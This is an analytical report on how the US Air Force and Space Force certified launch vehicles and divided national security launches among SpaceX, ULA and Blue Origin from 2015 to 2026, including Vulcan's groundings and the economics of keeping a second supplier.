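The guide calls for more scrutiny of rockets that make fewer certification flights. Vulcan made fewer than the Falcon 9, yet by every published count it faced less scrutiny. The Air Force may have trimmed the process after Welch's criticism. Its engineers may also have needed fewer checks because they already knew ULA's factories and methods from years of Atlas and Delta launches. Or the two offices may have counted differently, with the 2025 office grouping items that the earlier one listed separately. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right, and the question matters more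 now that faults have grounded Vulcan.

A month after the Falcon 9 was certified, one broke apart while carrying cargo to the International Space Station because a part supporting a helium bottle in the second stage had failed. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) faulted SpaceX for using industrial-grade steel for the part without adequate testing. The 700 audits might have caught this kind of weakness, but did not. The accident shows that a rocket can fail soon after certification, but it can't show that the audits were useless, since nobody knows what the rocket would have been like without them.

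The accident also raises doubts about Welch's advice to rely more on companies' engineers. NASA's inspector general found in 2016 that the agency's cargo program had left SpaceX and another supplier to evaluate launch risks themselves. But that program had departed from NASA's usual procedures for judging launch risk, so the finding is stronger evidence against departing from those procedures than against the NASA standard Welch admired.

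The Air Force kept SpaceX certified. It had always meant the certificate to cover only the design of the launch system and the company's ability to build and operate it. It still checked each launch separately. Two to four weeks before the planned date, the center's commander held a flight readiness review, weighed the remaining risks of the rocket and satellite, and could postpone the launch.

Certification and the readiness review both depend on the company doing careful work between the two. In December 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general found that SpaceX, ULA and the engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne were all managing quality inadequately while building hardware for launch systems that the Air Force had already certified.

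### When a certified rocket changes

Each certificate applied to a baseline configuration, a defined version of the rocket. The agencies' strategy defined a configuration by its main propulsive stages, so adding strap-on boosters did not by itself create a new one. But if a company made changes that would "substantially affect" factors such as engine thrust or operating time, certification had to start over. Each agency could decide for itself which changes were that serious.

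SpaceX tested this rule almost at once by launching an upgraded Falcon 9 on December 21, 2015. The first-stage engines produced 1.5 million pounds of thrust, up from 1.3 million, and the second stage had larger tanks and a longer engine nozzle. SpaceX also chilled the liquid oxygen to minus 340 degrees Fahrenheit instead of minus 298, which made it denser and let the tanks hold more. The company said the new version could lift 30 percent more, according to Spaceflight Now's *Falcon 9 upgrade receives blessing from U.S. Air Force*. The v1.1, which the Air Force had certified about eight months earlier, made its last flight on January 17, 2016.

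Under the guide's original terms, the upgraded rocket's higher thrust was a good reason to restart certification. Instead, Lieutenant General Samuel Greaves, commander of the Space and Missile Systems Center, changed the certified baseline to the upgraded rocket on January 25, 2016, five weeks after its only flight to that point. He used the authority Welch had recommended, which allowed approval with some work unfinished. The center's *SpaceX Falcon 9 Upgrade certified for National Security Space launches* does not list what engineers had re-examined, but it mentions that Air Force and SpaceX teams still had to complete the tasks needed to prepare the new rocket for military missions.

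The Air Force's decision not to start over was sensible, mainly because no military satellite was about to fly on the rocket. Starting over would have left SpaceX with a certificate for a rocket it no longer launched, and ULA would again have been the only company able to bid. A certificate for one version quickly loses its value when the maker keeps improving the product, as AI developers do.

But approving the upgrade early moved much of the work closer to launch, when it conflicted with the schedule. SpaceX's first launch under the program, of a GPS navigation satellite, slipped from May to December 2018, partly to leave time for technical work. Some items were still open at the flight readiness review, but the launch succeeded. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Certification of Space Launch Vehicles* (2020) warned that late data could leave the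 Air Force too little time for its own analysis. The Air Force answered that nearly all the technical work was complete by the review and that the rest was mostly paperwork. It cited the delay as proof that it would postpone a launch rather than accept too much risk. The inspector general dropped its recommendation after seeing more documents.

By then the Air Force had written a formal procedure for such decisions. It had found it needed a way to judge whether a rocket was mature enough before engineers finished validating the design, as Michlitsch and Strizzi (2018) explain in *Maturity Assessment Process for USAF New Entrant Launch Systems*. Instructions from April 2018 normally called for completing that validation 12 months before the first launch, but officials could adjust this target for each mission.

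Certifying reused boosters took much longer. SpaceX designed the Falcon 9's first stage to land and fly again, and it launched a used one for a commercial customer in March 2017. A used booster has been through launch, reentry, recovery and refurbishment, and any of these can weaken a part that was sound when new. The Air Force did not allow reused parts on the program's missions, and SpaceX did not ask it to certify them for the early GPS contracts. Congress then required the Air Force to consider reusable rockets in any competition from March 2019.

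That month the center issued separate requirements for reusable launch systems, in addition to the original guide. It later changed existing GPS contracts so that SpaceX could recover the boosters, with part of the savings going to the government. When the inspector general reported in September 2020, the program had not yet flown a reused part. A used Falcon 9 booster first carried a GPS satellite in June 2021, more than four years after the first commercial reuse. For the 2016 upgrade, the Air Force could approve a new design once and finish the details later, but the condition of a reused booster depends on its own history, so engineers have to assess each rocket as well as the design.

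## Dividing missions among certified providers, 2015 to 2026

SpaceX's certification in May 2015 allowed it to bid for national security launches but did not guarantee it any. At first the Air Force held a separate competition for each mission or small group of missions. In 2020 the Pentagon promised two companies each a planned share of several years' launches. The Space Force now uses both methods.

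### The GPS contest of 2015

In autumn 2015 the Air Force asked for bids to launch a GPS III satellite, one of a new generation of navigation satellites that resist jamming better. SpaceX and ULA were the only certified companies, and in November ULA announced that it would not bid.

The Air Force wanted each bidder to certify that money from other government contracts would not benefit the GPS launch. The rule addressed ULA's biggest advantage, the capability contract that already paid for its staff and launch pads. Part of ULA's (2015) explanation was that its accounting systems could not support such a certification. That is believable, since the Pentagon had never made the company divide those costs among missions.

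ULA also complained that the Air Force would take the cheapest acceptable bid, with no credit for reliability or past performance. Defense Daily's *ULA Declines Bid for GPS III Launch* called this surprising, because the Air Force had said in September that it would choose a winner based on "best value", which weighs price against other qualities.

Engines were the third obstacle. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted the use of Russian engines in national security launches, and ULA said it had no Atlas V engines available to bid. According to AmericaSpace's *ULA Firm On No Bid Face-off With USAF* (2015), however, the Air Force believed ULA had options that would have let it compete. ULA still had the Delta IV, which used an American engine, but was dropping it because it was so expensive.

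SpaceX won the contract in April 2016 at a fixed price of $82.7 million, which covered building the rocket, fitting the satellite and conducting the launch, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Air Force Awards GPS III Launch Services Contract* (2016). Lieutenant General Greaves told reporters that this was about 40 percent below the government's estimate for previous missions, according to Fortune's *SpaceX Undercuts ULA to Win Rocket Launch Contract With U.S. Air Force* (2016). The implied estimate is about $138 million, far below the $400 million average that SpaceX had cited in its lawsuit, so the size of the saving depends heavily on which earlier figure is used for comparison.

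The 40 percent figure is also a poor measure of the effect of bidding. Greaves mentioned a second bid but would not elaborate. Spaceflight101's *SpaceX Falcon 9 wins Air Force Launch Contract* reports that SpaceX made an unsolicited offer in 2012, before it was certified, to launch a GPS III satellite for $80 million. Its price in the formal contest was almost the same, which suggests that most of the saving came from letting a cheaper company in. SpaceX had also said that Air Force requirements added around 30 percent to the cost of a Falcon 9 launch. By that estimate, about $19 million of the contract price went to meeting them.

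Although ULA had not bid, its executives said they were cutting the price of an Atlas V launch to less than $100 million and eliminating 875 jobs, about a quarter of the workforce. Dropping the Delta IV left ULA with only one family of rockets, so it could no longer satisfy the assured access policy alone, and the government needed SpaceX or some other company as well.

The Air Force was unhappy with ULA's decision not to bid. In January 2016 it was considering ending the capability contract early, according to DSIAC's *US Air Force May Terminate Unique ULA Launch Contract* (2016). That March a ULA vice president, Brett Tobey, suggested to university students that the Pentagon had tilted the competition in ULA's favor and resented its withdrawal. Tobey resigned, and told investigators he had added drama to keep the students from looking at their iPhones. The DoD Office of Inspector General's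 *Investigation Regarding Assertions Made By Former United Launch Alliance Executive* (2016) found no evidence of collusion and concluded that ULA had no obligation to bid. Certification allows a company to compete but does not require it to, so a government with two certified suppliers may still receive only one bid.

Both companies won missions in later contests. In 2018 SpaceX received $290.6 million for three GPS III launches and ULA received $351.8 million for two other satellites, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Air Force Awards Launch Services Contracts to SpaceX and ULA*.

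### Paying for new rockets

The Air Force had two certified companies but could not choose between them for every mission. The Pentagon describes its needs with a set of standard destinations called reference orbits, and the 2019 competition had nine. The upgraded Falcon 9 could reach only four, according to GAO's *Blue Origin Florida, LLC* (2019). ULA was retiring the Delta IV, and its Atlas V used Russian engines, which Congress had barred from launches after fiscal year 2022.

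The Air Force responded as it had in 1998, by paying part of the cost of new rockets. In October 2018 it signed development agreements with ULA for Vulcan, Blue Origin for New Glenn and Northrop Grumman for OmegA. It pledged up to $967 million to ULA, $792 million to Northrop Grumman and $500 million to Blue Origin, and the companies were to contribute their own money. The agreements used other transaction authority, which lets the Pentagon fund prototypes outside most procurement rules.

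SpaceX received no money and sued in May 2019, objecting that the Air Force had funded three rockets that had never flown. A federal judge in California ruled against it in 2020. SpaceX had a point about the risk, since two of the three rockets never flew a national security mission under the contract that followed. But SpaceX already had a certified rocket, and funding the other three, for up to about $2.3 billion, gave the government a chance of having more companies able to bid.

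### Four bidders for two contracts

In May 2019 the Air Force opened a competition for five years of launch orders. It planned two contracts, one for about 60 percent of the launches and the other for about 40 percent, and estimated 34 launches in all. Technical quality alone counted for significantly more than price.

Bidders had to offer fixed prices for 12 sample missions spread over the nine orbits. The Air Force kept secret how many of each it expected to buy, so that companies could not adjust their prices for the missions that would count most. Blue Origin protested this and several other terms to GAO, which also rules on bidders' complaints. GAO found the secrecy reasonable.

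It upheld one complaint. The Air Force had said it would choose the two proposals, out of four, that offered the best value "when combined". Its contracting officer explained that if the two highest-scoring companies had the same weakness, the Air Force could pass over the runner-up and pick the third company, whose weaknesses differed from the leader's.

This is a sensible way to choose for a buyer worried about common-cause failures, and the competitors did share weaknesses. Blue Origin makes the main engines for both ULA's Vulcan and its own New Glenn, and Northrop Grumman makes the Vulcan's solid boosters. SpaceX was the only one of ULA's three rivals that did not supply part of the Vulcan's propulsion.

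GAO still ruled against the Air Force. The runner-up would have lost on a standard that the Air Force had not defined. No company could meet that standard by improving its own proposal, because bidders cannot know what their rivals are offering unless they collude. The Air Force's acquisition chief, Will Roper, announced new criteria three days after the ruling, SpaceNews reported. The decision does not appear to stop an agency from asking for independent suppliers, but the agency would have to define independence in advance, for example by setting rules about who makes the engines.

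GAO rejected Blue Origin's broader objection that the contest came too early and closed the market for too long. The Air Force had planned to give the companies at least 18 months between the development agreements and the competition, but it signed the agreements late, and they got less than 12. Blue Origin wanted the government to buy two years of launches at a time, so that newcomers could finish their rockets and try again. GAO answered that the law requires an open contest for what the government needs now, but not additional awards to encourage private investment. It treated the rest of the objection as a policy disagreement outside its role.

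Blue Origin's argument was stronger as policy than as law. In August 2020 the Pentagon awarded 60 percent of the launches to ULA, which had bid a rocket that did not fly until 2024, and the rest to SpaceX. The awards were to support more than 30 heavy-lift launches from fiscal 2022 through 2027 (Strout, 2020, *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts*). The Air Force then stopped funding the two losing bidders, Northrop Grumman and Blue Origin. Northrop Grumman abandoned its OmegA rocket, and Blue Origin had to continue without the government's money or any prospect of these launches for years.

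The shares were targets, and by the end of the ordering period the government had assigned 26 launches to ULA and 22 to SpaceX, a split of 54 to 46 percent.

### Two lanes

The current contracts, known as Phase 3, cover orders from fiscal 2025 through 2029. The Space Force expected to buy 84 launches, nearly twice as many as under the previous contracts, and it divided them by how much risk was acceptable for each mission.

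Lane 2 covers the most demanding missions, about 54 in all, and keeps the system of planned shares, but three companies hold contracts instead of two. SpaceX expects 28 launches (52 percent), ULA 19 (35 percent) and Blue Origin seven (13 percent). The U.S. Space Force describes SpaceX's and ULA's shares as about 60 and 40 percent of Lane 2, but those percentages fit only the 47 launches planned for those two companies.

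Lane 1 is for missions that can tolerate more risk, and the original plan included about 30 of them. A decade earlier, the Air Force had put nearly every satellite in its most protected class. In Lane 1, the satellite's owner can choose how closely government engineers check the rocket, and can accept more risk for a cheaper and faster launch. Contract holders compete for each order, and no company has a planned share.

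Lane 1 began in June 2024 with three companies (Blue Origin, SpaceX and ULA) and a ceiling of $5.6 billion, according to *Space Force picks three firms to compete for $5.6B in launch contracts* (Albon, 2024). Rocket Lab and Stoke Space joined through on-ramps in 2025, as did Impulse Space and Relativity Space in 2026. A newcomer can join before its rocket has flown but cannot compete for missions until it has launched successfully once. In the meantime, Impulse and Relativity each received $5 million to assess their capabilities and plan how the government would check their vehicles, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Access Awards 2 Contracts to On-Ramp New Providers*.

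Lane 1 has seven providers, but the government does not have seven rockets to choose from. Impulse is contributing a kick stage, a small vehicle that moves a satellite to its final orbit after another company's rocket carries it to space, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Space Force Expands NSSL Vendor Pool To More Than Rocket Builders*. Several of the other providers are still developing their rockets.

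SpaceX has won the big orders. In January 2026 it received $739 million of Lane 1 work for the NRO and the Space Development Agency, which is building a network of missile-tracking satellites. *SpaceX Books $1.6B in Space Force Task Orders* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company received another $178.5 million in April for two launches and $1.6 billion in July for 18 more. That month the Space Force raised the Lane 1 ceiling to $17 billion, according to *Space Force Raises NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Contract Ceiling to $17B* (Edwards, 2026). The ceiling limits what the government may order but does not guarantee orders to any company.

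The July order shows why an on-ramp alone may do little for newcomers. The Space Force awarded the contract two months after identifying the need, and companies had one of those months to write proposals. All 18 launches must leave from Vandenberg, and the Space Force expects to finish them by the end of 2027. A company with one successful flight could legally compete for the contract but would struggle to carry it out. Speed, one of Lane 1's main attractions, favors companies that already have rockets on hand.

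### Shares and prices

The table shows some of the competitive awards for which the government has published both a price and a number of launches. Each average is the price divided by the number of launches.

| Award | Company | Launches | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS III, 2016 | SpaceX | 1 | $82.7 million | $83 million |
| GPS III, 2018 | SpaceX | 3 | $290.6 million | $97 million |
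| Two satellites, 2018 | ULA | 2 | $351.8 million | $176 million |
| Lane 2, fiscal 2025 | SpaceX | 7 | $845.8 million | $121 million |
| Lane 2, fiscal 2025 | ULA | 2 | $427.6 million | $214 million |
| Lane 2, fiscal 2026 | SpaceX | 5 | $714 million | $143 million |
| Lane 2, fiscal 2026 | ULA | 2 | $428 million | $214 million |
| Lane 1, April 2026 | SpaceX | 2 | $178.5 million | $89 million |
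| Lane 1, July 2026 | SpaceX | 18 | $1.6 billion | $89 million |

In the first two years of Lane 2, SpaceX received 12 missions for $1,559.8 million and ULA received four for $855.6 million. SpaceX therefore got 75 percent of the missions, well above its planned share, but 65 percent of the money. To reach 19 launches, ULA would need 15 of the remaining 38, or 39 percent, after receiving a quarter of the first 16. All seven of Blue Origin's launches are still to come.

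The averages for those two years are $130 million for SpaceX and $214 million for ULA, but they are poor guides to what each company would charge for the same job because the missions differ. Two of SpaceX's fiscal 2025 missions carry NRO satellites to lower-energy orbits, which take less rocket power. ULA's two were a GPS satellite and a missile-warning satellite bound for a high orbit. SpaceX also had a GPS satellite of the same type that year, which would make a fair comparison, but Space Systems Command published only a total for each company, without prices for individual missions.

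Harder missions probably don't explain the whole gap. SpaceX's average cost per launch rose by $22 million in fiscal 2026, when four of its five missions reportedly needed the Falcon Heavy, a much larger rocket made of three Falcon 9 cores, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Wins Five, ULA Two in $1.14 Billion Space Force Launch Awards*. Those five missions still cost a third less per launch than ULA's.

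The order prices may also not include everything the government pays. When the Space Force announced the Lane 2 contracts, it expected SpaceX's to be worth $5.9 billion, ULA's $5.4 billion and Blue Origin's $2.4 billion. Dividing by each company's planned launches gives about $212 million, $282 million and $341 million per launch, far above the prices of the missions assigned so far. The 2019 competition priced some services by the year, separately from the launches. If the current contracts work the same way, much of the difference could be fixed cost, which adds more to the cost of each launch when a company has few of them. In November 2026 the Pentagon modified all three contracts, with a combined ceiling of $985 million, according to EconoTimes' *Three Firms Receive Launch Contract Modifications With a $985 Million Ceiling*.

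The evidence that competition lowered prices is good for the years just after 2015 but weaker for later years. GAO thought even the prospect of a rival probably helped the Air Force in its 2013 negotiations with ULA. The first contest produced a price well below the government's estimate, and ULA cut its costs. Since then, both companies' average prices on the demanding missions have risen. Inflation and harder orbits explain some of the increase, and nobody can observe what a monopoly would have charged. The Lane 1 orders are more encouraging because, at $89 million a launch, they cost only a little more than the 2016 GPS launch despite a decade of inflation, though the satellites and orbits differ.

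### What a second supplier costs

A buyer that splits its purchases pays for two factories and two workforces, and buys some launches from the more expensive company. In return it gets a competitor that can keep the cheaper company's prices down, and a replacement if that company's rocket stops flying.

If SpaceX could have flown ULA's four missions at SpaceX's average price, the government paid roughly $84 million extra for each, or $336 million over two years. If that gap held for all 19 of ULA's planned launches, the premium would total about $1.6 billion, or $320 million for each of the five years of orders. The true premium is smaller to the extent that ULA's missions are harder.

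The effect of competition on prices could cover that by itself. Buying 47 launches at the two companies' current averages would cost $7.7 billion, or $164 million each, which is 26 percent more than SpaceX's average. So the split costs no more than buying only from SpaceX if SpaceX, without a rival, would charge at least 26 percent more than it does now. An increase that large seems possible, because the old government estimate was about two-thirds higher than SpaceX's bid in the 2016 contest. But ULA had higher costs than SpaceX as well as a monopoly, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the difference came from each.

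The value of a replacement depends on three quantities. Call the yearly chance that a long grounding stops the cheaper supplier *p*, the chance that the second supplier can take over *q*, and the cost of the delays it would prevent *L*. As insurance, the second supplier is worth its yearly premium *P* if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *P*

With a 10 percent chance of a long grounding and an 80 percent chance that the replacement works, the delays would have to cost more than $4 billion to justify a premium of $320 million. If the replacement worked only 40 percent of the time, the threshold would be $8 billion. Avoiding a gap in missile warning could plausibly be worth that much to the government, but avoiding a few months' wait for one more communications satellite probably would not. The case for a second supplier therefore depends on the most important satellites, and it weakens quickly if the second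 rocket is unreliable or already fully booked.

The government had paid ULA's higher prices as insurance against a SpaceX failure, but in 2026 it needed SpaceX to cover for ULA. Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026) reported that booster faults had grounded ULA's Vulcan for nine months, and SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported that the Space Force had moved six missions to SpaceX.

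Guaranteed shares also weaken price competition. Under the 2019 rules, with 34 launches expected, the winner would get about 20, the runner-up about 14 and the third-placed company none. Companies therefore competed hardest to avoid third place, and a company confident of finishing in the top two had less reason to cut its price. Today's Lane 2 has three places, worth 28, 19 and seven launches. If only three companies can realistically bid, each can count on at least seven launches.

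In a 1992 article on split-award auctions, James Anton and Dennis Yao studied a related problem, in which a buyer can either divide an order between two suppliers or give it all to one. Each supplier can block a split by asking a very high price for its part. If both prefer to share the order, they can sustain a profitable price for the split without talking to each other. The buyer can counter this by credibly threatening to give the whole order to one company, but the assured access policy weakens that threat for launches.

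The other defense is to have more qualified bidders than contracts. In 2019 the Air Force had four bidders for two places, partly because it had paid three of them to develop rockets. On-ramps pursue the same goal at $5 million per newcomer, far less than the development agreements of 2018 cost, but the companies have to raise the money for the rocket themselves.

A third supplier adds less protection than a second. If each company's rocket were unavailable a tenth of the time, for unrelated reasons, the government would have no rocket 10 percent of the time with one supplier, 1 percent with two and 0.1 percent with three. The main benefit of giving Blue Origin seven launches is therefore another bidder for the next round of contracts. The added protection is also smaller than that calculation implies, because the Vulcan and New Glenn use the same main engine. A serious defect in it could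 ground both rockets and leave the Space Force with only SpaceX.

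## Vulcan's groundings and the return to one flying provider, 2024 to 2026

When ULA's Vulcan rocket was certified in March 2025, the Space Force had two companies to choose from for its most demanding launches and expected Blue Origin to become the third. By early December 2026, only SpaceX could fly those missions. Vulcan had just lost a payload, and Blue Origin's New Glenn had not flown since one exploded on its launch pad in May.

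### Vulcan's first five flights

Vulcan lifts off on two methane-burning BE-4 engines from Blue Origin and up to six solid-fuel boosters from Northrop Grumman. A nozzle at the base of each booster channels the exhaust. If the nozzle breaks, the booster loses thrust and the rocket gets an uneven push. Only two of the five flights went as planned, according to Marcia Smith (2026), in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails*:

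| Flight | Date | Mission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2024 | Private lunar lander | As planned |
| 2 | October 2024 | Second certification flight | Booster nozzle failed, but the rocket reached its planned orbit |
| 3 | 2025 | First national security mission | As planned |
| 4 | February 2026 | Space Force satellites (USSF-87) | Booster nozzle failed, but the satellites reached their planned orbits |
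| 5 | November 2026 | 40 Amazon internet satellites | All satellites lost |

On the October 2024 flight, the nozzle on one of the two boosters disintegrated. The first and second stages made up for the lost thrust. SatNews attributes the failure to a manufacturing defect. ULA believed it had solved the problem, and the Space Force certified the rocket nearly six months after the flight.

The same kind of failure recurred on February 12, 2026, less than 30 seconds into Vulcan's fourth flight, this time on one of four boosters. The rocket still carried its satellites to geosynchronous orbit, about 22,300 miles up. But *Space Force Reassigns GPS III Launch to SpaceX's Falcon 9* (Collins, 2026) reported that the Space Force stopped putting military satellites on Vulcan, which it had scheduled for seven national security missions that year. At a House subcommittee hearing in March, chairman Scott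 DesJarlais predicted a delay of at least six months.

It took nine. Engineers from ULA, Northrop Grumman and the Space Force looked for the cause, and Northrop test-fired a booster. In October ULA announced that the engineers had identified "several potential contributors" and had changed the nozzle's design and manufacture to address them. ULA decided to fly the new nozzle while testing continued, reasoning that a flight would supply useful data. The rocket carried Amazon's satellites, so a commercial customer bore the risk of that flight.

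Vulcan failed on its November 15 launch, although all six boosters worked. According to ULA's *Vulcan Leo 1 updates* (2026), the first stage produced too little thrust from just after liftoff. It separated at too low an altitude and speed for the second stage to make up the difference, even though the second stage's engines ran normally. Contact ended about ten minutes into the flight. This was the first mission ULA had lost outright.

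Three days later, ULA traced the low thrust to an inadequate supply of propellant to the first-stage engines. Wall (2026) reported in *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'* that the root cause was still unknown. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, is overseeing ULA's investigation and must approve its final report.

The November flight is only weak evidence that the new nozzle works. Vulcan's first four flights used 12 boosters, and two of their nozzles failed. If each old nozzle had a one-in-six chance of failing, six of them would all work about a third of the time.

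### What certification missed

The Space Force knew about the first nozzle failure when it certified Vulcan, and a nozzle failed again on the second flight after certification. The first investigation may have found the wrong cause, it may have found the right one but the fix did not work, or the two failures may have had different causes. ULA has not published enough detail to settle this, and its phrase "potential contributors" suggests that its engineers had not confirmed a single cause after nine months.

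There was a reasonable case for certifying the rocket. Vulcan had reached its planned orbit on both certification flights, once with a damaged booster, which showed that the design had margin. The two-flight route also came with the closest engineering scrutiny. But a longer series of flights would probably have exposed the weakness. At a failure rate of one booster in six, four more flights with four boosters each would have had about a 95 percent chance of another nozzle failure.

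But Vulcan took almost three years to make its first five flights. If the Space Force had required six for certification, Vulcan would still be uncertified, and SpaceX would have had no certified rival for new missions ever since ULA retired its older rockets. The Space Force had to choose between certifying a second rocket early and waiting until it had flown many times. If the Space Force made a mistake, it was assigning important satellites to Vulcan on the assumption that the nozzle problem was over.

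The November failure, on Vulcan's first flight with six boosters, began in a different part of the rocket. Extra boosters do not count as a new configuration, so a six-booster Vulcan would not have needed a new certificate to carry a military satellite. A certificate can therefore cover versions of a rocket that have never flown. ULA has not linked the number of boosters to the fuel problem.

Vulcan may need to be recertified as well as repaired. In Novelly (2026), *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*, Todd Harrison, a space analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wondered how long ULA would need "to get certified again" for sensitive payloads. The Air Force did not withdraw SpaceX's certification after the 2015 Falcon 9 accident, so ULA may not have to start over. But Vulcan's case is harder, because it has had trouble on three of its five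 flights and in two separate systems.

### How a satellite changes rockets

Rockets differ in how they hold a satellite, how hard they shake it and where they release it, so engineers have to match each satellite to its rocket. This is one reason launches take so long to arrange. For the GPS III navigation satellites, a program called Rapid Response Trailblazer does the matching for both companies' rockets in advance, so a satellite can change rockets late in its preparation.

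The last GPS III satellite, SV-10, shows how quickly a launch can move between providers. Vulcan was to launch it in March 2026. On March 20 the Space Force moved it to a Falcon 9 with a target of late April, a delay of about a month, according to SatNews, which later reported its successful deployment. It was the fourth GPS III satellite to move from Vulcan to Falcon 9. isstracker.pl's *Another GPS launch shifts from ULA to SpaceX as Vulcan investigation continues* (2026) reports that the earlier three launched in December 2024, May 2025 and January 2026. The Space Force had therefore practiced the switch before the February failure, while Vulcan was late or still building up its launch rate.

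When the Space Force moves a launch from one company to another, it trades launches so that each company keeps roughly its planned number. In return for SV-10, ULA received USSF-70, a prototype refueling tanker that SpaceX had been due to launch. The tanker will fly no earlier than summer 2028. For the previous satellite, SV-09, ULA received a later GPS satellite that had been booked on a Falcon Heavy, according to Behind the Black's *ULA loses another launch contract to SpaceX*. An official said in that article that the trade was meant to get capability into orbit as soon as possible.

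This arrangement avoids a new competition while a finished satellite sits in storage. ULA keeps its future revenue, which matters if the government wants it to survive as a second supplier. Because ULA expects a later mission in exchange, it has less reason to resist giving up the current one.

However, each trade puts a future satellite on the rocket that is having problems. SpaceX gets the urgent launch, and ULA gets a later one on the assumption that Vulcan will have recovered by then. That assumption was reasonable in March, when the known problem was a nozzle failure that Vulcan had twice survived. It looks weaker after November, although the Space Force could trade those missions again. A company that keeps the same number of missions also loses little by failing, at least under this contract.

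By October 2026 the Space Force had reassigned six missions to SpaceX, by SatNews's count. NASA reassigned one too, moving SunRISE, a set of six small satellites that will study space weather, from Vulcan to a Falcon Heavy in July (Dinner 2026, *Vulcan Centaur swapped out again*).

### Satellites that have to wait

A delay can be kept to a month only if the satellite already fits the other rocket and the other company has a rocket ready. Many military satellites lack at least one of these.

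Some satellites need a rocket that can take them directly to geosynchronous orbit. Most rockets leave a satellite in a lower transfer orbit, and it climbs the rest of the way with its own engines over days or weeks. Marcia Smith's *ULA's Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly* (2026) explains that Vulcan can deliver satellites directly, as it did in February. A satellite built for direct delivery may not carry enough fuel to make the climb itself. SpaceX's alternative is the Falcon Heavy, which flies far less often than the Falcon 9 and is already assigned most of SpaceX's fiscal 2026 missions.

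Preparing a one-of-a-kind satellite for two rockets is also awkward, because the builder would pay the full cost for a single launch, while the GPS program could spread it over a series of nearly identical satellites. The Air Force Research Laboratory's prototype for tracking objects between Earth and the Moon also changed launch providers, but its launch is not expected until mid-2027, according to Aviation Week's *AFRL Cislunar Space Tracking Prototype Due To Launch In Mid-'27* (2026).

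A satellite's owner could require compatibility with two rockets from the start. This adds cost to every satellite and may limit the design to the smaller payload space or the harsher launch conditions of the two. The expense would be easy to defend for missile-warning satellites, but probably not for an experiment that can wait a year.

### New Glenn and the shared engine

In the spring, Blue Origin's New Glenn reused a booster for the first time but left its satellite in an unplanned orbit, SatNews reported. About a month later, in May, a New Glenn exploded on the launch pad during a test firing. The Amazon satellites it was due to carry were not yet attached. Blue Origin hopes to fly again in January 2027, according to an internal memo that Novelly cites. The rocket still has to complete its certification flights, so a successful launch in January would not immediately give the Space Force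 a second provider.

SatNews attributes most of Vulcan's nearly four-year delay to problems getting its main engine, the BE-4, ready on time. New Glenn uses the same engine. ULA's early finding points to the fuel supply as the cause of Vulcan's loss of thrust in November, rather than the BE-4, which was an obvious suspect. Aviation Week's *Vulcan Probe Shifts To Fuel Supply, A Reprieve For BE-4* (2026) describes the engines as preliminarily ruled out.

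A simple model shows how much a shared part can matter. Reliability engineers call it the beta-factor model. Suppose that each of two providers is unable to fly for a fraction *q* of the time, and that a share *b* of those outages comes from a cause that stops both. Then the fraction of time when neither can fly is about

*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

The first term is the time lost to shared faults. In the second, (1 − *b*)*q* is the time each provider loses to faults of its own, and squaring it gives the chance that separate outages happen to overlap. (Adding the terms slightly overcounts, because a shared outage can begin during a separate one.)

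Suppose two providers are each out 20 percent of the time, and a quarter of that time is due to faults they share. Shared faults then stop both for 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 percent of the time. Each is out another 15 percent of the time from its own faults, and those outages overlap by chance for 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent of the time. Both are therefore out 7.25 percent of the time, or about 26 days a year. If their outages were entirely independent, both would be out 4 percent of the time, or about 15 days a year.

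The quarter is only an illustration, since nobody has published an estimate for the BE-4. The effect of a shared fault also depends heavily on how reliable the providers are otherwise:

| Each provider out | Both out, no shared faults | Both out, a quarter of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 4% | 7.25% |
| 50% | 25% | 26.6% |

Sharing an engine can triple the time when neither of two dependable rockets can fly, but it hardly matters for undependable ones, because their separate problems already overlap so often. Vulcan has so far belonged in the last row of the table, having been unavailable for military flights for about half of the time since its certification. Its nine-month grounding came from a solid booster, which New Glenn does not have, so the BE-4 engine they share cannot explain why neither rocket could fly that summer. For now, the Space Force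 would gain more from making either rocket dependable than from replacing the engine in one of them, though the shared engine will become the larger worry once both are dependable.

A third provider with different engines helps a great deal. If SpaceX were also unavailable 20 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three providers would be unavailable together only 1.45 percent of the time in the middle case. SpaceX's two rockets are a poor substitute for separate providers because the Falcon Heavy is built from Falcon 9 cores, and a fault in those could ground both.

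Besides engines, launch companies can share suppliers and launch sites. ULA called off its first attempt at the November launch because a pump failed at a nitrogen plant owned by Air Liquide, an industrial gas company. Any other launch pad that uses that plant would have the same weakness. Vulcan, New Glenn and many Falcon 9s fly from Cape Canaveral, where a single hurricane could stop all of them for a while.

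### Eligible companies and spare rockets

Three companies hold Space Force contracts for the most demanding missions, and seven hold contracts for the less demanding ones. The contracts make these companies legally eligible to compete but don't guarantee spare capacity, meaning a finished rocket, a free launch pad and a crew in the months when a satellite needs them. After November, only SpaceX had spare capacity for the most demanding missions.

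ULA had replaced its two proven rocket families with the new Vulcan and could no longer fall back on them. The last Delta IV flew in April 2024, and the Atlas V made its final national security launch that July, before Vulcan's first nozzle failure. Six Atlas Vs remain, but they are under contract to Boeing for its Starliner crew capsule, and their Russian engines rule them out for national security launches anyway.

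Even if Vulcan were flying normally, it would have little room for extra missions. ULA began 2026 with a backlog of more than 80 missions, and Amazon alone has booked 38 Vulcan launches. ULA hoped to launch up to 22 times that year, but Vulcan flew twice. Even at 22 launches a year, clearing the backlog would take more than three and a half years.

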